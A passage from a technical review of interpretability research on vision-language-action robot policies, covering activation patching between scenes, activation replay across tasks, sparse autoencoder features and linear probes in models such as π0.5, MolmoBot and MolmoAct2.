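5. Run it on the recipient input again, but overwrite the chosen activations with the donor's. Let the rest of the network compute from the altered state.
6. Compare the two planned movements, then repeat with other layers, tokens and noise.

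Both recipient runs use the same noise, so any difference between them comes from the patch. The team repeated the whole procedure with eight noise draws to guard against a result that depends on one draw.

An older alternative to patching is to set activations to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why patching is usually better. Zeroing an activation changes the output if the activation matters for anything, whereas patching changes only what differs between the two runs. Zeroed activations are also unlike those the network normally produces, much as a grey patch is unlike the images it normally receives. In their example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the original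 sentence shows where it handles the language. For a robot, changing the request traces the choice of object, and swapping the two objects on the table traces the layout. Neither comparison would reveal a component that works the same way for apples and bananas, on the left or on the right.

A failed patch is harder to interpret than a successful one. If two layers both supply the target location, replacing one may change little because the other still supplies the original location. If the network needs two pieces of information together, replacing only one may also have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to OR and AND gates, and recommend patching in both directions between the two inputs.

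There are two kinds of place to patch in a VLA. A backbone patch replaces the activations z at layer ℓ and token positions T,

z(ℓ, T) ← z(ℓ, T) from the donor

and everything after that layer, in both the backbone and the action expert, responds to the change. An interface patch leaves the backbone's own computation alone. It replaces only C(j), the information that the backbone supplies to block j of the action expert:

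C(j) ← C(j) from the donor

The backbone patch shows where information can affect the movement by any later route, while the interface patch shows which connections the action expert receives it through.

### Measuring how far the arm turns

To score a patch, the team converts the planned actions into a path of the robot's hand and compares three such paths. Let o be the path from the unaltered recipient run, p the path after the patch, and r a reference path, which the policy plans in the recipient's scene when the instruction requests the other object. Each is a vector of hand positions. The normalised trajectory shift is

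E = ⟨p − o, r − o⟩ / ‖r − o‖²

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. E is the distance the patch moves the plan towards the reference, as a fraction of the full distance.

Suppose that the original plan ends 10 centimetres to the left of centre, at −10, and the reference plan ends at +10. After the patch, the plan ends at +4. The patch moved it by 14 centimetres and the full distance is 20, so

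E = (14 × 20) / 20² = 0.7

A value of 0 means no movement towards the other object, and 1 means the full distance. Patches can also make the arm overshoot (above 1) or push it away (below 0).

E only measures movement along the line between the two plans. If the patch in the example also pushed the hand 6 centimetres forward, E would still be 0.7. The team also computed the root-mean-square distance between the original and patched paths, which counts movement in every direction. The same connections stood out. An average E of 0.5 could mean that every patched plan ended halfway between the objects, or that half the plans switched completely and the others didn't switch at all.

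The reference must also differ from the original path, or E is undefined. A policy that ignores its instruction would plan the same movement for both requests, so this method can trace how a policy uses a request only if the policy responds to requests.

### Three comparisons

The aim is to find out what a patch has carried across. The candidates are the variables in G = V(S): the layout V, the requested object S and the target location G. In a single experiment, several of them often predict the same movement. The team therefore runs each patch under three comparisons:

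- A changes the object but not the target location.
- B changes both the object and the target location, in one fixed scene.
- C changes the target location but not the object.

For example, a recipient scene has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the robot is asked for the apple. Without a patch, the arm goes left.

In comparison A, the donor scene has the objects swapped and the donor instruction requests the banana. The banana is now on the left, so the donor run also goes left. If a patch copies only the layout, the recipient run will go right, where the apple is in the donor scene. If it copies only the requested object, the recipient run will also go right, where the banana is in its own scene. If it copies only the target location, nothing will change, because that location is "left" in both runs.

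In comparison B, the donor has the same scene and a request for the banana. Copying the layout has no effect because the layouts are identical, but copying either the object or the location sends the arm to the right. In comparison C, the donor has the exchanged scene and the same request for the apple, which is now on the right. Copying the object has no effect, but copying either the layout or the location sends the arm to the right.

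| What the patch copies | A: banana, objects exchanged | B: banana, same scene | C: apple, objects exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout V | Right | Left | Right |
| Requested object S | Right | Right | Left |
| Target location G | Left | Right | Right |
| V and S together | Left | Right | Right |

Copying any one variable leaves the arm on the left in exactly one comparison, so the results of all three comparisons together identify which variable was copied. The last row follows from the same equations. A patch that copies both the layout and the object makes the recipient compute the position of the donor's object in the donor's layout, which is the donor's target location. The three comparisons therefore cannot distinguish this patch from one that copies the location itself.

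The team photographed 13 pairs of household objects on a real table, each in both left–right arrangements, giving 26 scenes. With two possible requests per scene, each comparison has 26 pairs of inputs. Patching in both directions with eight noise draws gives 416 patches for each layer and group of tokens. These all come from the same 13 object pairs, so they are not independent tests.

Each scene also has only two possible target locations, so a representation that encoded only "the one on the left" would pass these tests as well as one that encoded an exact position. The team makes no claim about the form of G, which could be a coordinate or a plan for a particular movement.

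### What reaches the action expert

The team patched each connection between the backbone and the action expert separately, then every group of three neighbouring connections. The table gives the largest effects, averaged over comparisons B and C. Replacing all the connections at once in B would give E = 1, because the expert would receive exactly what it receives in the reference run.

| Model | Connections | Best single connection | Best three neighbours |
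|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | 36 | Over 0.5 | Close to 0.7 |
| π0.5 | 18 | Over 0.35 | Over 0.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | 36 | Nearly 0.3 | Over 0.4 |

Most other connections had comparatively little effect. The team calls the narrow band of one to three layers with the largest effect the action-conditioning interface. In MolmoBot, the effect peaks at layer 24, about two thirds of the way through the backbone. For π0.5, three connections together had about twice the effect of the best single one, as would be expected if neighbouring layers supply overlapping information.

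"Narrow" describes MolmoBot and π0.5 better than MolmoAct2, where patching the best group of three moves the plan less than half the distance. The team also ran the opposite test, patching every connection except the strongest one or three. Leaving those out greatly reduced the shift, but the remaining connections together still had an appreciable effect. The influence is therefore concentrated in the band but not confined to it.

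In comparison A, E never exceeded 0.022 in either direction, at any connection or group of three in any of the models. The donor run in A differs from the recipient in both its picture and its request, so if the band carried only the layout or only the object's identity, the patch should have sent the arm to the other side. The near-zero effects in A and large effects in B and C are consistent with the band carrying the target location.

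It also matches the last row of the table. An interface patch replaces the information from every token at once, so the band might still deliver the layout and the object separately, with the action expert combining them. To test this, the team patched only some of the backbone's tokens at the same layers. Separately patching the image tokens, the object's name or all the text shifted the plan by at most 0.05 in A, compared with 0.42 to 0.88 in B and C.

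If the layout were still on the image tokens and the object on its name, patching either one alone should have turned the arm in A. The team takes this as ruling out the alternative. However, the layout and the object could both have moved to the same text tokens without being combined, and a patch on all the text would then copy them together. That seems a less natural arrangement than a single location, but these comparisons can't exclude it.

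### From the picture and the name to a place

Patching the backbone shows that image tokens carry the layout in the early layers. Copying the more influential camera's tokens moved the plan almost all the way to the other object in comparisons A and C. That camera was the wrist camera in π0.5 and MolmoBot, and the external camera in MolmoAct2. The result for π0.5 agrees with the masking experiments on LIBERO, in which the model failed completely without its wrist camera.

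The token for the object's name carries the choice of object, again in the early layers. Copying "banana" over "apple" sent the arm to the banana in A and B. In A, the donor's banana was on the left, but the arm went right, to the recipient's own banana, so the patch did not simply copy a destination. In C, where both instructions name the same object, patching this token had little effect in MolmoAct2.

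These early results are partly a check on the method. Replacing a token near the input is almost the same as changing the picture or the word, and a policy that can do the task should respond to that. Both effects fade with depth while another effect appears elsewhere, which is more informative.

In comparison C, the donor and the recipient receive the same words, so any difference between their text tokens must come from the images. Copying those tokens from the middle and later layers redirected the arm. In A, text patches at these layers had little effect, so the pattern across the comparisons again matches what we would expect for the target location.

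These comparisons test whether a policy computes a location or recalls it. A policy that recalled a place from the name "apple" would plan the same destination in both arrangements, and exchanging its text activations in C would have no effect. A policy that recalled a task from the scene's appearance would make the same plan for both requests in B. The strong effects in both comparisons mean that, on these tables, the three models computed the location at least partly from the current picture and the current request.

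That doesn't contradict the earlier results on LIBERO, where π0.5 mostly went to where the requested object had been in training. Fine-tuning on fixed layouts may lead a model to rely on recalled locations even though it can compute them in other settings. Running the three comparisons on a LIBERO checkpoint would test this. If a name retrieves a stored place, patching the name should still redirect the arm in B, but patching later text tokens should have little effect in C.

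### Which words carry the location

For MolmoAct2, the team searched for the smallest group of text tokens that could reproduce most of the effect of patching all 79 (leaving out those that encode the robot's state). The search added the most helpful remaining token at each step until patching the group produced at least 75% of the effect of patching all the text in comparison C.

At layer 18, four tokens were enough to keep 89% of the effect. They were the object's name, the full stop at the end of the request, the word "The" after it, and the "the" in a later phrase about the robot's current state. At layers 19 to 21, the group grew to 10 or 11 tokens. At layer 22, a marker that prompts the model to produce an action, together with four tokens near sentence boundaries, kept 77%. The marker's own effect peaks around layers 22 and 23, so information about the target location seems to gather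 at the marker shortly before the end of the useful layers.

The token for a full stop can contain the position of an apple. Tokens after the object's name can draw on both the images and the request, and a full stop or an article may have little meaning of its own to preserve. An evaluator who examined only the image tokens, or only the object's name, could miss most of the information that directs the arm.

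The groups also worked with noise draws that the search had not used, keeping 72% to 90% of the effect. But the scenes were the same, so other objects or prompts might give different groups. Finding a sufficient group also doesn't show that the location is encoded nowhere else, and the team says it isn't claiming that a variable exists only at the tokens where a patch could transfer it.

### Why π0.5 differs

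In comparison B, the donor and the recipient have identical images and differ only in the request. Patching image tokens had exactly zero effect in MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. In π0.5, patching them at intermediate layers redirected the arm.

Copying image-token activations between the two requests has zero effect because of the attention masks, which determine which tokens can take information from which others. MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 have backbones from the Molmo2 family. As *Molmo2* (2026) describes, image tokens in this family can attend to one another, even across images, so information from the wrist view can reach tokens of the external view. But image tokens cannot attend to the instruction, so their activations are identical for both requests and copying them changes nothing. The zero is therefore a useful check that the patching code works.

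In π0.5, image tokens can attend to the instruction. They cannot attend to the planned movement, because the action expert receives information from the backbone but sends none back (*π0.5*, 2025). The patches in B show that these tokens change with the instruction and that the change affects the arm. Patching the image tokens at these layers also redirects the arm in C but no longer has an effect in A, so these tokens seem to have changed from representing the layout to representing the target location.

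The same experiment can thus mean different things in different models. Copying a middle-layer image token can transfer only information about the scene in MolmoAct2, but in π0.5 it may transfer information that already combines the scene with the request. Image tokens are named for where they enter the network, so the name is not a reliable guide to what they contain ten layers later.

MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 gave very similar results apart from the choice of camera, although their robot training was different. According to *MolmoB0T* (2026), MolmoBot trained only on simulated demonstrations, while MolmoAct2 learned from recordings of real robots. The team infers that the backbone's architecture, particularly the mask, shapes where a model stores this information. The mask certainly determines what image tokens can contain, but the two models also share much of their pretraining, which could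 explain the rest of the pattern. Three models aren't enough to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the mask.

### A different way to patch the action expert

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* applies patching inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Its experiments use 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations and corrupt the instruction in five ways: substituting synonyms, substituting more general words, reversing directions, naming absent objects, or removing the text.

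The effects in GR00T N1.7 were mostly in the early layers of the expert. In π0.5, they were in the earliest layers and some later ones. This does not necessarily conflict with a single band at the later connections of π0.5, because the experiments differ in several ways. The score here is the error in predicting the demonstrated movement, which rises when a plan gets worse for any reason, whereas E rises only if the plan turns towards a particular object. The scenes in LIBERO-Long also mostly reveal the task without the instruction. The study therefore shows where a changed instruction affects the prediction, but not whether the policy interpreted the change correctly.

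It also tests a popular way to save computation. Ordinary patching needs another run for every layer and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run, using

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∇M

where a_clean and a_corrupt are the activations with the correct and the corrupted instruction, and ∇M is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation in the corrupted run. This treats the network as if its response were a straight line between the two activations.

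The estimates' correlation with real patches was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimate at four layers of π0.5 was close to zero, while real patching showed a clear negative effect. The estimates therefore need to be checked against real patches on the same model before they are used. The apple-and-banana results are based on more than 775,000 real interventions, not estimates.

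In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions had some of the largest estimated effects on the model's output but barely changed the overall structure of its internal representations. Small internal differences can have large effects on the output, so measuring how similar two sets of activations are cannot replace an intervention.

### Keeping only the band

If the action expert mostly depends on a few connections, a policy should work without the others. The team tested this on MolmoBot, using three simulated benchmarks of 1,000 episodes each. They put some versions through the full robot training with only the selected connections. For others, they removed the remaining connections from the released policy and trained it for 50,000 more updates. An episode counts as a success if the policy met the goal at any point.

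| Connections kept | Training | Pick up | Pick and place | Place next to an object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released policy | 62.0% | 57.4% | 21.2% | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25 | Full | 57.7% | 59.2% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 | Full | 63.0% | 53.0% | 20.8% | 45.6% |
| Layers 23–25 | Adapted | 56.8% | 55.4% | 23.1% | 45.1% |
| Layer 24 | Adapted | 54.7% | 54.0% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
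| Layer 12 | Adapted | 25.7% | 20.9% | 6.9% | 17.8% |

With 3 of its 36 connections, the fully trained policy scored within 0.2 points of the released one, a difference smaller than the margin of about 1.7 points on each average. It also needed 33% less computation per action chunk, because the backbone can stop after layer 25 and the expert has fewer connections to process.

The policy that kept only layer 12 did far worse. It received the shorter training, so it is fairer to compare it with the adapted layer 24 policy, which reached 44.5%, but the gap is still 27 points. This agrees with the patching results, since the location had not yet formed in the earlier layers. But keeping only layer 12 also discards everything the backbone computes afterwards, so the result doesn't show that layer 24 is special among the later layers. A policy that kept only a later layer, such as layer 30, would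 have been a useful second control.

The test also partly addresses the main limit of the patching experiments, which cover only the first moment of an episode because clean pairs of inputs are harder to get for later moments. The reduced policies completed whole tasks, so a few connections can also carry enough information for grasping, lifting and releasing an object. The original policy may not have used the same connections for those phases, because retraining could have moved the information into these connections.

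The team then restricted π0.5 to layers 14 to 16 of its 18 and ran it on a real robot. After the same fine-tuning, the restricted policy succeeded in 67 of 100 trials and the ordinary one in 64. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 percentage points, so the trials rule out a collapse in the success rate but not a moderate gain or loss. Results varied widely by task. The restricted policy put a marker in a mug in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for the ordinary policy, but put a mug in a bin in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 3.

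Four of the tasks required putting a particular object in the bin, so they depended most on the instruction. On these tasks, the restricted policy succeeded in 24 of 40 trials and the ordinary policy in 19. The restricted policy's successful trials were also faster, averaging 26.5 seconds across the tasks, compared with 34.9 for the ordinary policy. The saving in computation is too small to explain the difference in speed. The team suggests that the representations in these layers may be less prone to overfitting, but has not tested this.

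## Replaying one task's activations in another scene

The apple and banana patching experiments cover a single planned movement. Grant and colleagues extend patching to whole rollouts. They record a policy's activations while it completes task A, then write them into the same policy while it runs in scene B with the instruction for task B. If the arm still follows A's path, the copied activations are enough to determine the movement.

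### How the replay works

At every time step t of the rollout in scene B, and for each chosen layer ℓ, they set

H(B, ℓ, t) ← H(A, ℓ, t)

where H is the layer's output. For π0.5, the main experiment replaces the output of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action positions. The rest of the network still receives scene B's images and instruction. If the rollout outlasts the recording, the policy continues without injection, which affected fewer than 5% of rollouts.

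To decide which task the arm is following, Grant and colleagues compare its action a(t) with the actions from ordinary rollouts of A and B. They use the cosine between two action vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

Δ(t) = cos( a(t), a_A(t) ) − cos( a(t), a_B(t) )

The override rate is the share of cases that favour A, after excluding near-ties:

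override rate = P( Δ > τ | |Δ| > τ ), with τ = 0.05

If the cosine is 0.70 with A and 0.60 with B, Δ is 0.10 and the case counts for A. If the cosines are 0.70 and 0.67, Δ is only 0.03, so the case is a tie and is excluded. The formula counts time steps, but Grant and colleagues report the results as shares of rollouts. They also report a second rate, P(Δ > 0), which includes ties in the total.

| Model | Rollouts | Completed task B | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties | Measure used with ties |
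|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | Action direction |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% | Action direction |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% | Hand velocity |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% | Hand velocity |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% | One verdict per rollout |

The choice of measure hardly matters for π0.5, where only 0.3% of steps are ties. For X-VLA, 60.0% of steps are ties by action direction, so its 99.8% rate covers only a minority of steps. Including the ties lowers that rate to 39.5%. Some of the ties may occur because an action vector includes rotation and the gripper command as well as the direction of travel, so two different movements can look alike while the gripper stays open.

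Ties can't explain GR00T's fall from 57.0% to 6.7%, since only 5.6% of its steps are ties when measured by hand velocity. The fall must come from the change of measure or from which rollouts were included, since only 180 had saved paths. Either way, the action commands leaned slightly towards A, while the hand rarely moved as in A. GR00T also never completed task B, so an injection can stop a policy from doing one task without making it do another.

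### Checking that the arm follows task A

To test whether any large disturbance could push the policy into a familiar movement, Grant and colleagues replaced the recorded activations in π0.5 with random vectors of the same length. The arm's actions favoured A in 45.5% of 200 rollouts, which is about chance, and had almost no similarity to either task. So the content of the recorded activations matters. The result is also a baseline for the table, where rates near 50% may mean that the arm was following neither task.

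The override rate can be high even when the arm doesn't follow A's path closely. In a smaller test on π0.5, all 35 rollouts with full injection counted as A, although their actions had an average cosine of only 0.55 with A's, compared with 0.15 with B's. Playing A's recorded steps in a shuffled order still gave override rates between about 70% and 87%, depending on the checkpoint. Moving in A's general direction is evidently often enough for a rollout to count as A.

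Comparing whole paths is a stricter test. Grant and colleagues did this with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two paths in time before measuring the distance between them. The injected path was closer to A's than to B's in 90.7% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal and 86.4% on Spatial, but only 45.8% on Long. They attribute the Long result to injection cutting those rollouts short, though it comes from just 24 rollouts.

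The effect also grows with the proportion of A's activations in the mix. With one part of A's activations to three parts of the policy's own, 4 of 35 rollouts followed A, and success on task B fell from 97% to 54%. With equal parts, 34 of 35 followed A.

### Injecting the expert or the backbone

SmolVLA's 52.1% override rate is the average of two very different results. Injecting the action expert's activations gave a rate of 78.6%, and the arm reached for the wrong places. Injecting the backbone's activations gave 25.6%, and the arm mostly stalled until time ran out. Grant and colleagues conclude that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement.

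They attribute SmolVLA's lower override rate to the alternating layers of its expert, but the injection was also weaker. Because of how SmolVLA is coded, they could replace only what one component of each layer adds to the activations, whereas in the other models they replaced the layer's entire output. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the alternating layers from that of the weaker injection.

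A less disruptive experiment on the backbone supports its role in choosing the goal. Grant and colleagues reused their filler-word prompts but restored the activations at only the instruction's positions, using values recorded with the real instruction. π0.5 then succeeded in 137 of 150 LIBERO-Goal rollouts, close to its normal rate. Adding a single fixed direction to those positions at an early layer gave 113 successes, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone and expert.

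Here the expert still had to plan the movement from the scene in front of it. But the recorded activations came from the same scene, with the objects in their usual places, so the policy could have found the object or recalled where it usually is.

### The physical robot

Grant and colleagues repeated the replay on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and the fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. They used two of these tasks for the replay, stacking a grey block on a blue one and putting a plush toy in a bowl.

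| Injection | Blocks task injected, toy requested | Toy task injected, blocks requested |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 followed the injected task | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight trials that don't count as following the toy task, the arm first reached for the toy and went elsewhere only after failing to grasp it. The arm's first target therefore matched the injected task in all 52 trials.

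They then moved the injected task's object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position. If that position was empty, the gripper closed on nothing, and if the two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

### Are the movements tied to coordinates?

Grant and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of "coordinate-bound motor programs". On this account, the scene selects a movement learned in training, and the action expert carries it out at fixed positions in the workspace, regardless of what is there now. They argue that this explains why VLAs fail when somebody moves an object a few centimetres.

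We can't tell from the replay whether the policy found the toy's location in the image or recalled it from training. Suppose a policy locates the toy perfectly in every image. By the last layers of its action expert, it has turned that location into a movement, so the activations recorded there describe a movement to where the toy stood during the recording. If someone moves the toy and writes those activations back in, the arm will go to the old location. It would also go there if the policy had recalled the location from training.

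For π0.5, the result follows almost directly from the choice of layers. Overwriting the last two layers fixes the velocity that the expert predicts at each flow-matching step. The policy starts from its own noise ε_B and then takes exactly the steps of the recorded run, which turned noise ε_A into the chunk C_A. It therefore ends at

C = C_A + ( ε_B − ε_A )

Scene B doesn't appear in this formula. If both runs use the same noise, the last term disappears and the policy outputs the recorded chunk exactly, as Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation. They matched the noise on the UR10e but not in the main simulated experiments, which probably explains why the simulated arm's motion only loosely resembled A. In effect, the replay on the physical robot played back recorded commands, so it couldn't respond to a moved toy.

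Another result fits this explanation. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 10%, 30% and 100% of the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, and all three versions followed the injected task in 54 of 54 rollouts. They predict that more varied training data would make a policy harder to override, but variety should make no difference if the override comes from overwriting the last layers.

The replay also doesn't show that the movement is tied to coordinates in the workspace. In LIBERO, π0.5 outputs changes in the hand's position rather than absolute positions, so repeating the same changes from the same starting pose brings the arm to the same place. Starting the replay with the arm 10 centimetres to one side would help to distinguish a stored sequence of changes from a stored destination, because the arm should end 10 centimetres off only in the first case. Grant and colleagues say they did not test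 a related alternative, that the movement is tied to the scene rather than the workspace.

Results from a second model, MolmoAct2, show that a late representation of the target's position is compatible with grounding. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes two kinds of edit to this model. In one, adding a fixed vector at a single late token shifted the planned movement towards the other of two objects on a table. The same vector worked with object pairs that the experimenters had not used to find it, so the token evidently encodes a position.

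The other edit changed the early representation of the object's name, so that the model processed a request for the banana as a request for the apple. The experimenters applied this edit throughout each rollout on a real robot and placed the objects and the basket at random for each trial. The arm reached for the substituted object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56. MolmoAct2 can therefore find objects in different positions, even though its late layers carry a target position.

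### Relocation tests to run with a replay

The replay shows that the activations in the expert's last layers are enough to determine π0.5's movement, and that nothing later in the network uses the current image to correct the movement. To find out whether the policy computed the target or recalled it, an evaluator has to move the object and run the policy without injecting activations.

Grant and colleagues did this on the UR10e, and the arm went to the moved object, so they attribute the fixed destination in the replay to the injected activations. But they give no count for these trials, and a shift of 10 to 15 centimetres is an easy test for π0.5, which reached nearby moved targets on LIBERO-Goal but missed most of the distant ones. The robot may still have headed for a roughly memorised location and used camera input to correct the last part of the movement.

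Larger moves, scored by Reach, would be a harder test. The evaluator could also inject only the activations at the instruction's positions, with the requested object away from its training location. If the arm goes to the object, the injected request made the policy locate it in the scene, whereas if the arm goes to the training location, the request triggered a stored location. Injecting the expert's last layers can't distinguish these cases, because the network has determined the destination by then.

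Grant and colleagues report one observation that suggests recall. After the injected sequence ended, the UR10e performed fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions. Because injection had stopped, this is better evidence about the policy's own behavior than the 50 replayed trials, although Grant and colleagues give no count for it either.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Replay swaps in thousands of numbers at once. To find smaller parts of the computation, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild each activation vector h from a few entries in a long list of directions:

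h ≈ b + Σ z(i) d(i)

Here d(i) is the i-th direction, z(i) is its strength, and b is a constant vector. For any one activation, only a small number of the strengths, often 64, are nonzero. Researchers call a direction and its strength a feature, and they interpret it by looking at when it is active.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in π0.5 that activates when the hand is above the object it is about to grasp. Adding the feature's direction to the activations during LIBERO rollouts made the arm approach the object and hover over it without picking it up. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* identifies such directions without sparse autoencoders, finding ones in the feed-forward layers of π0 and OpenVLA that correspond to how fast and which way the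 robot moves.

Removing a feature means subtracting its contribution and leaving everything else in place:

h′ = h − z(i) d(i)

Before doing this, an evaluator should check that the autoencoder preserves the policy's behaviour. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations at a middle layer of OpenVLA with a reconstruction that captured 99.9% of their variance, and the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks each part of an action from 256 discrete values, so a small error can change which value it picks, and the errors build up over a rollout. π0.5, which outputs continuous actions, kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer they tested.

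### What happens when a feature is removed

In experiments by Grant and colleagues, removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28% of feature and task combinations for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They suggest that the networks spread each concept over several features, so the others can make up for a missing one. A feature might also be irrelevant to the task, or affect the movement without changing whether the task succeeds.

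Jin and colleagues observed the last possibility when they strengthened a randomly chosen feature in π0.5's action expert by half. The robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average and still succeeded in all 30 trials.

The effect of removing a feature also depends on which part of the network it is in. Jin and colleagues found recurring events in the hand's path, such as approaching or releasing an object, and ranked features by how closely changes in their activation matched those events. They removed the top-ranked features one at a time and compared the effects with those of removing randomly chosen features.

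| Part of the model | Change in success, top-ranked features | Change in success, random features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | −19.2 points | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | −81.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

A collapse in success after removing a feature from the action expert doesn't show that the policy relies on a shortcut. In OpenVLA and π0.5's action expert, removing a feature selected for one task lowered success on other tasks in the suite by nearly as much, so many of these features probably serve movements that every task needs. Removing such a feature breaks those movements whether the policy bases them on the current scene or recalls them from training.

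### General and memorised features

Swann and colleagues tried to measure memorisation directly by sorting features. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes, and memorised if it is tied to a few particular demonstrations. Their classifier uses four statistics from the training data:

- coverage c, the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active
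- onsets o, the average number of times it switches on in those episodes
- peak a, its average maximum strength
- run length r, the average share of an episode for which it stays on

They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and fitted a logistic regression. For LIBERO, the result was

P(general) = σ( −4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r )

where σ converts the sum into a probability. By this measure, 97.4% of the features in four backbone layers of π0.5 were memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and 89.2% after fine-tuning on the more varied DROID. For OpenVLA trained on LIBERO-Goal, the figure was 99.6%.

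These percentages depend heavily on the classifier's decision boundary. For example, a feature could switch on exactly once in every episode, perhaps at the first grasp, with a peak of 0.5 and a run length of 0.2. Its sum is −0.32 and its probability is 0.42, so the LIBERO classifier classifies it as memorised, although it is active in every episode. The DROID classifier has different weights and gives the same feature a probability of 0.78. Part of the gap between 97.4% and 89.2% could therefore come from using two classifiers.

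Swann and colleagues recommend using the shares to compare models rather than relying on the absolute values. They also describe features that fit neither category. Some respond to a general event that is rare in the data, and the classifier labels these as memorised. The classifier correctly labelled nearly all of the hand-labelled features, but the researchers had left ambiguous features out of that set.

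A comparison that uses a single classifier is more reliable. On DROID, ordinary fine-tuning gave a median probability of 0.18 to 0.19, and a method that shields the backbone from the action expert's training signal gave 0.21. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small.

The autoencoder may also make features look more specific than they are. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* shows that ordinary sparse autoencoders can split one continuous quantity, such as the hand's position, among several features that each cover part of its range. A feature for one corner of the table would be active in few episodes, so it could be mistaken for a memory of those episodes. The paper also criticises earlier work for averaging activations over tokens or using small samples.

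Its alternative gives each feature three numbers instead of one, so that a single feature can represent a position. In the test with randomly placed objects, the policy completed the redirected task in 93.3% of trials with edits based on these features, compared with 75.0% with edits based on ordinary features trained on the same data. Ordinary features did better when the experimenters edited the image tokens.

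*Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses the four statistics but divides general features into those that reflect the current situation and those that predict what comes next. Its memorised category includes features for particular objects. A policy has to represent a particular object to find it, so these features are not a fault. Testing whether memorised features support a shortcut would require removing them, moving the object, and checking whether the arm still goes to the old place.

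## Separating what a policy encodes from what it uses

A policy's activations can identify the requested object even when the arm goes to a different one. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept the scenes of LIBERO-Object fixed and changed only the name of the object to fetch. A simple classifier could recover the new name from π0.5's activations with essentially perfect accuracy, but the arm headed for the newly requested object in only 13.0% of rollouts. The models whose prompts Grant and colleagues could decode behaved similarly.

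### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe takes an activation vector h and computes a score for each possible answer c:

score(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. The experimenter fits its weights w and offsets b on labelled examples, leaves the policy unchanged, and measures accuracy on held-out examples. Held-out examples are essential because Jiang and colleagues had 60 combinations of scene and request in LIBERO-Object, and an activation vector usually has far more than 60 entries, so a probe could fit even random labels to the examples it was trained on.

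A probe can perfectly decode a feature that has no effect on the policy's actions. Suppose the activation has two entries. The first is +1 if the request is for butter and −1 if it is for milk, and the second is the coordinate where the gripper will close. If the action expert multiplies the first entry by 0 and the second by 1, a probe on the first entry always identifies the request, but flipping that entry's sign doesn't change the arm's motion. The experimenter chose the probe's weights, and the policy need not use similar ones.

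Where the probe is applied also matters. Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations at the instruction's own tokens, and every request used the same sentence with a different name, so those tokens contained the answer from the start. High accuracy therefore shows that fine-tuning didn't erase the name, but not that the policy connected it to anything in the images. Their second probe, which identifies the scene, is more informative about this connection. The real-robot scenes all used the same six requests, so information about the scene could only have reached the instruction tokens from the images, and accuracy was again near 100%.

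A probe can become part of a causal test if the experimenter removes the direction it uses:

h′ = h − ( (w · h) / ‖w‖² ) w

After this edit, w · h′ is zero for every input, so a probe that relies on w alone gives the same output every time. Grant and colleagues use this kind of projection to check their action probes. If the robot's movement changes, the policy was using something along that direction. If the movement stays the same, the policy may still have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

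### Four policies that fetch the old object

Jiang and colleagues tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. In the main test, they asked for a different object that was visible and within reach, and recorded which object the arm made a committed attempt to approach or handle.

| Setting | Policy | Requested object | Original target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
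| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
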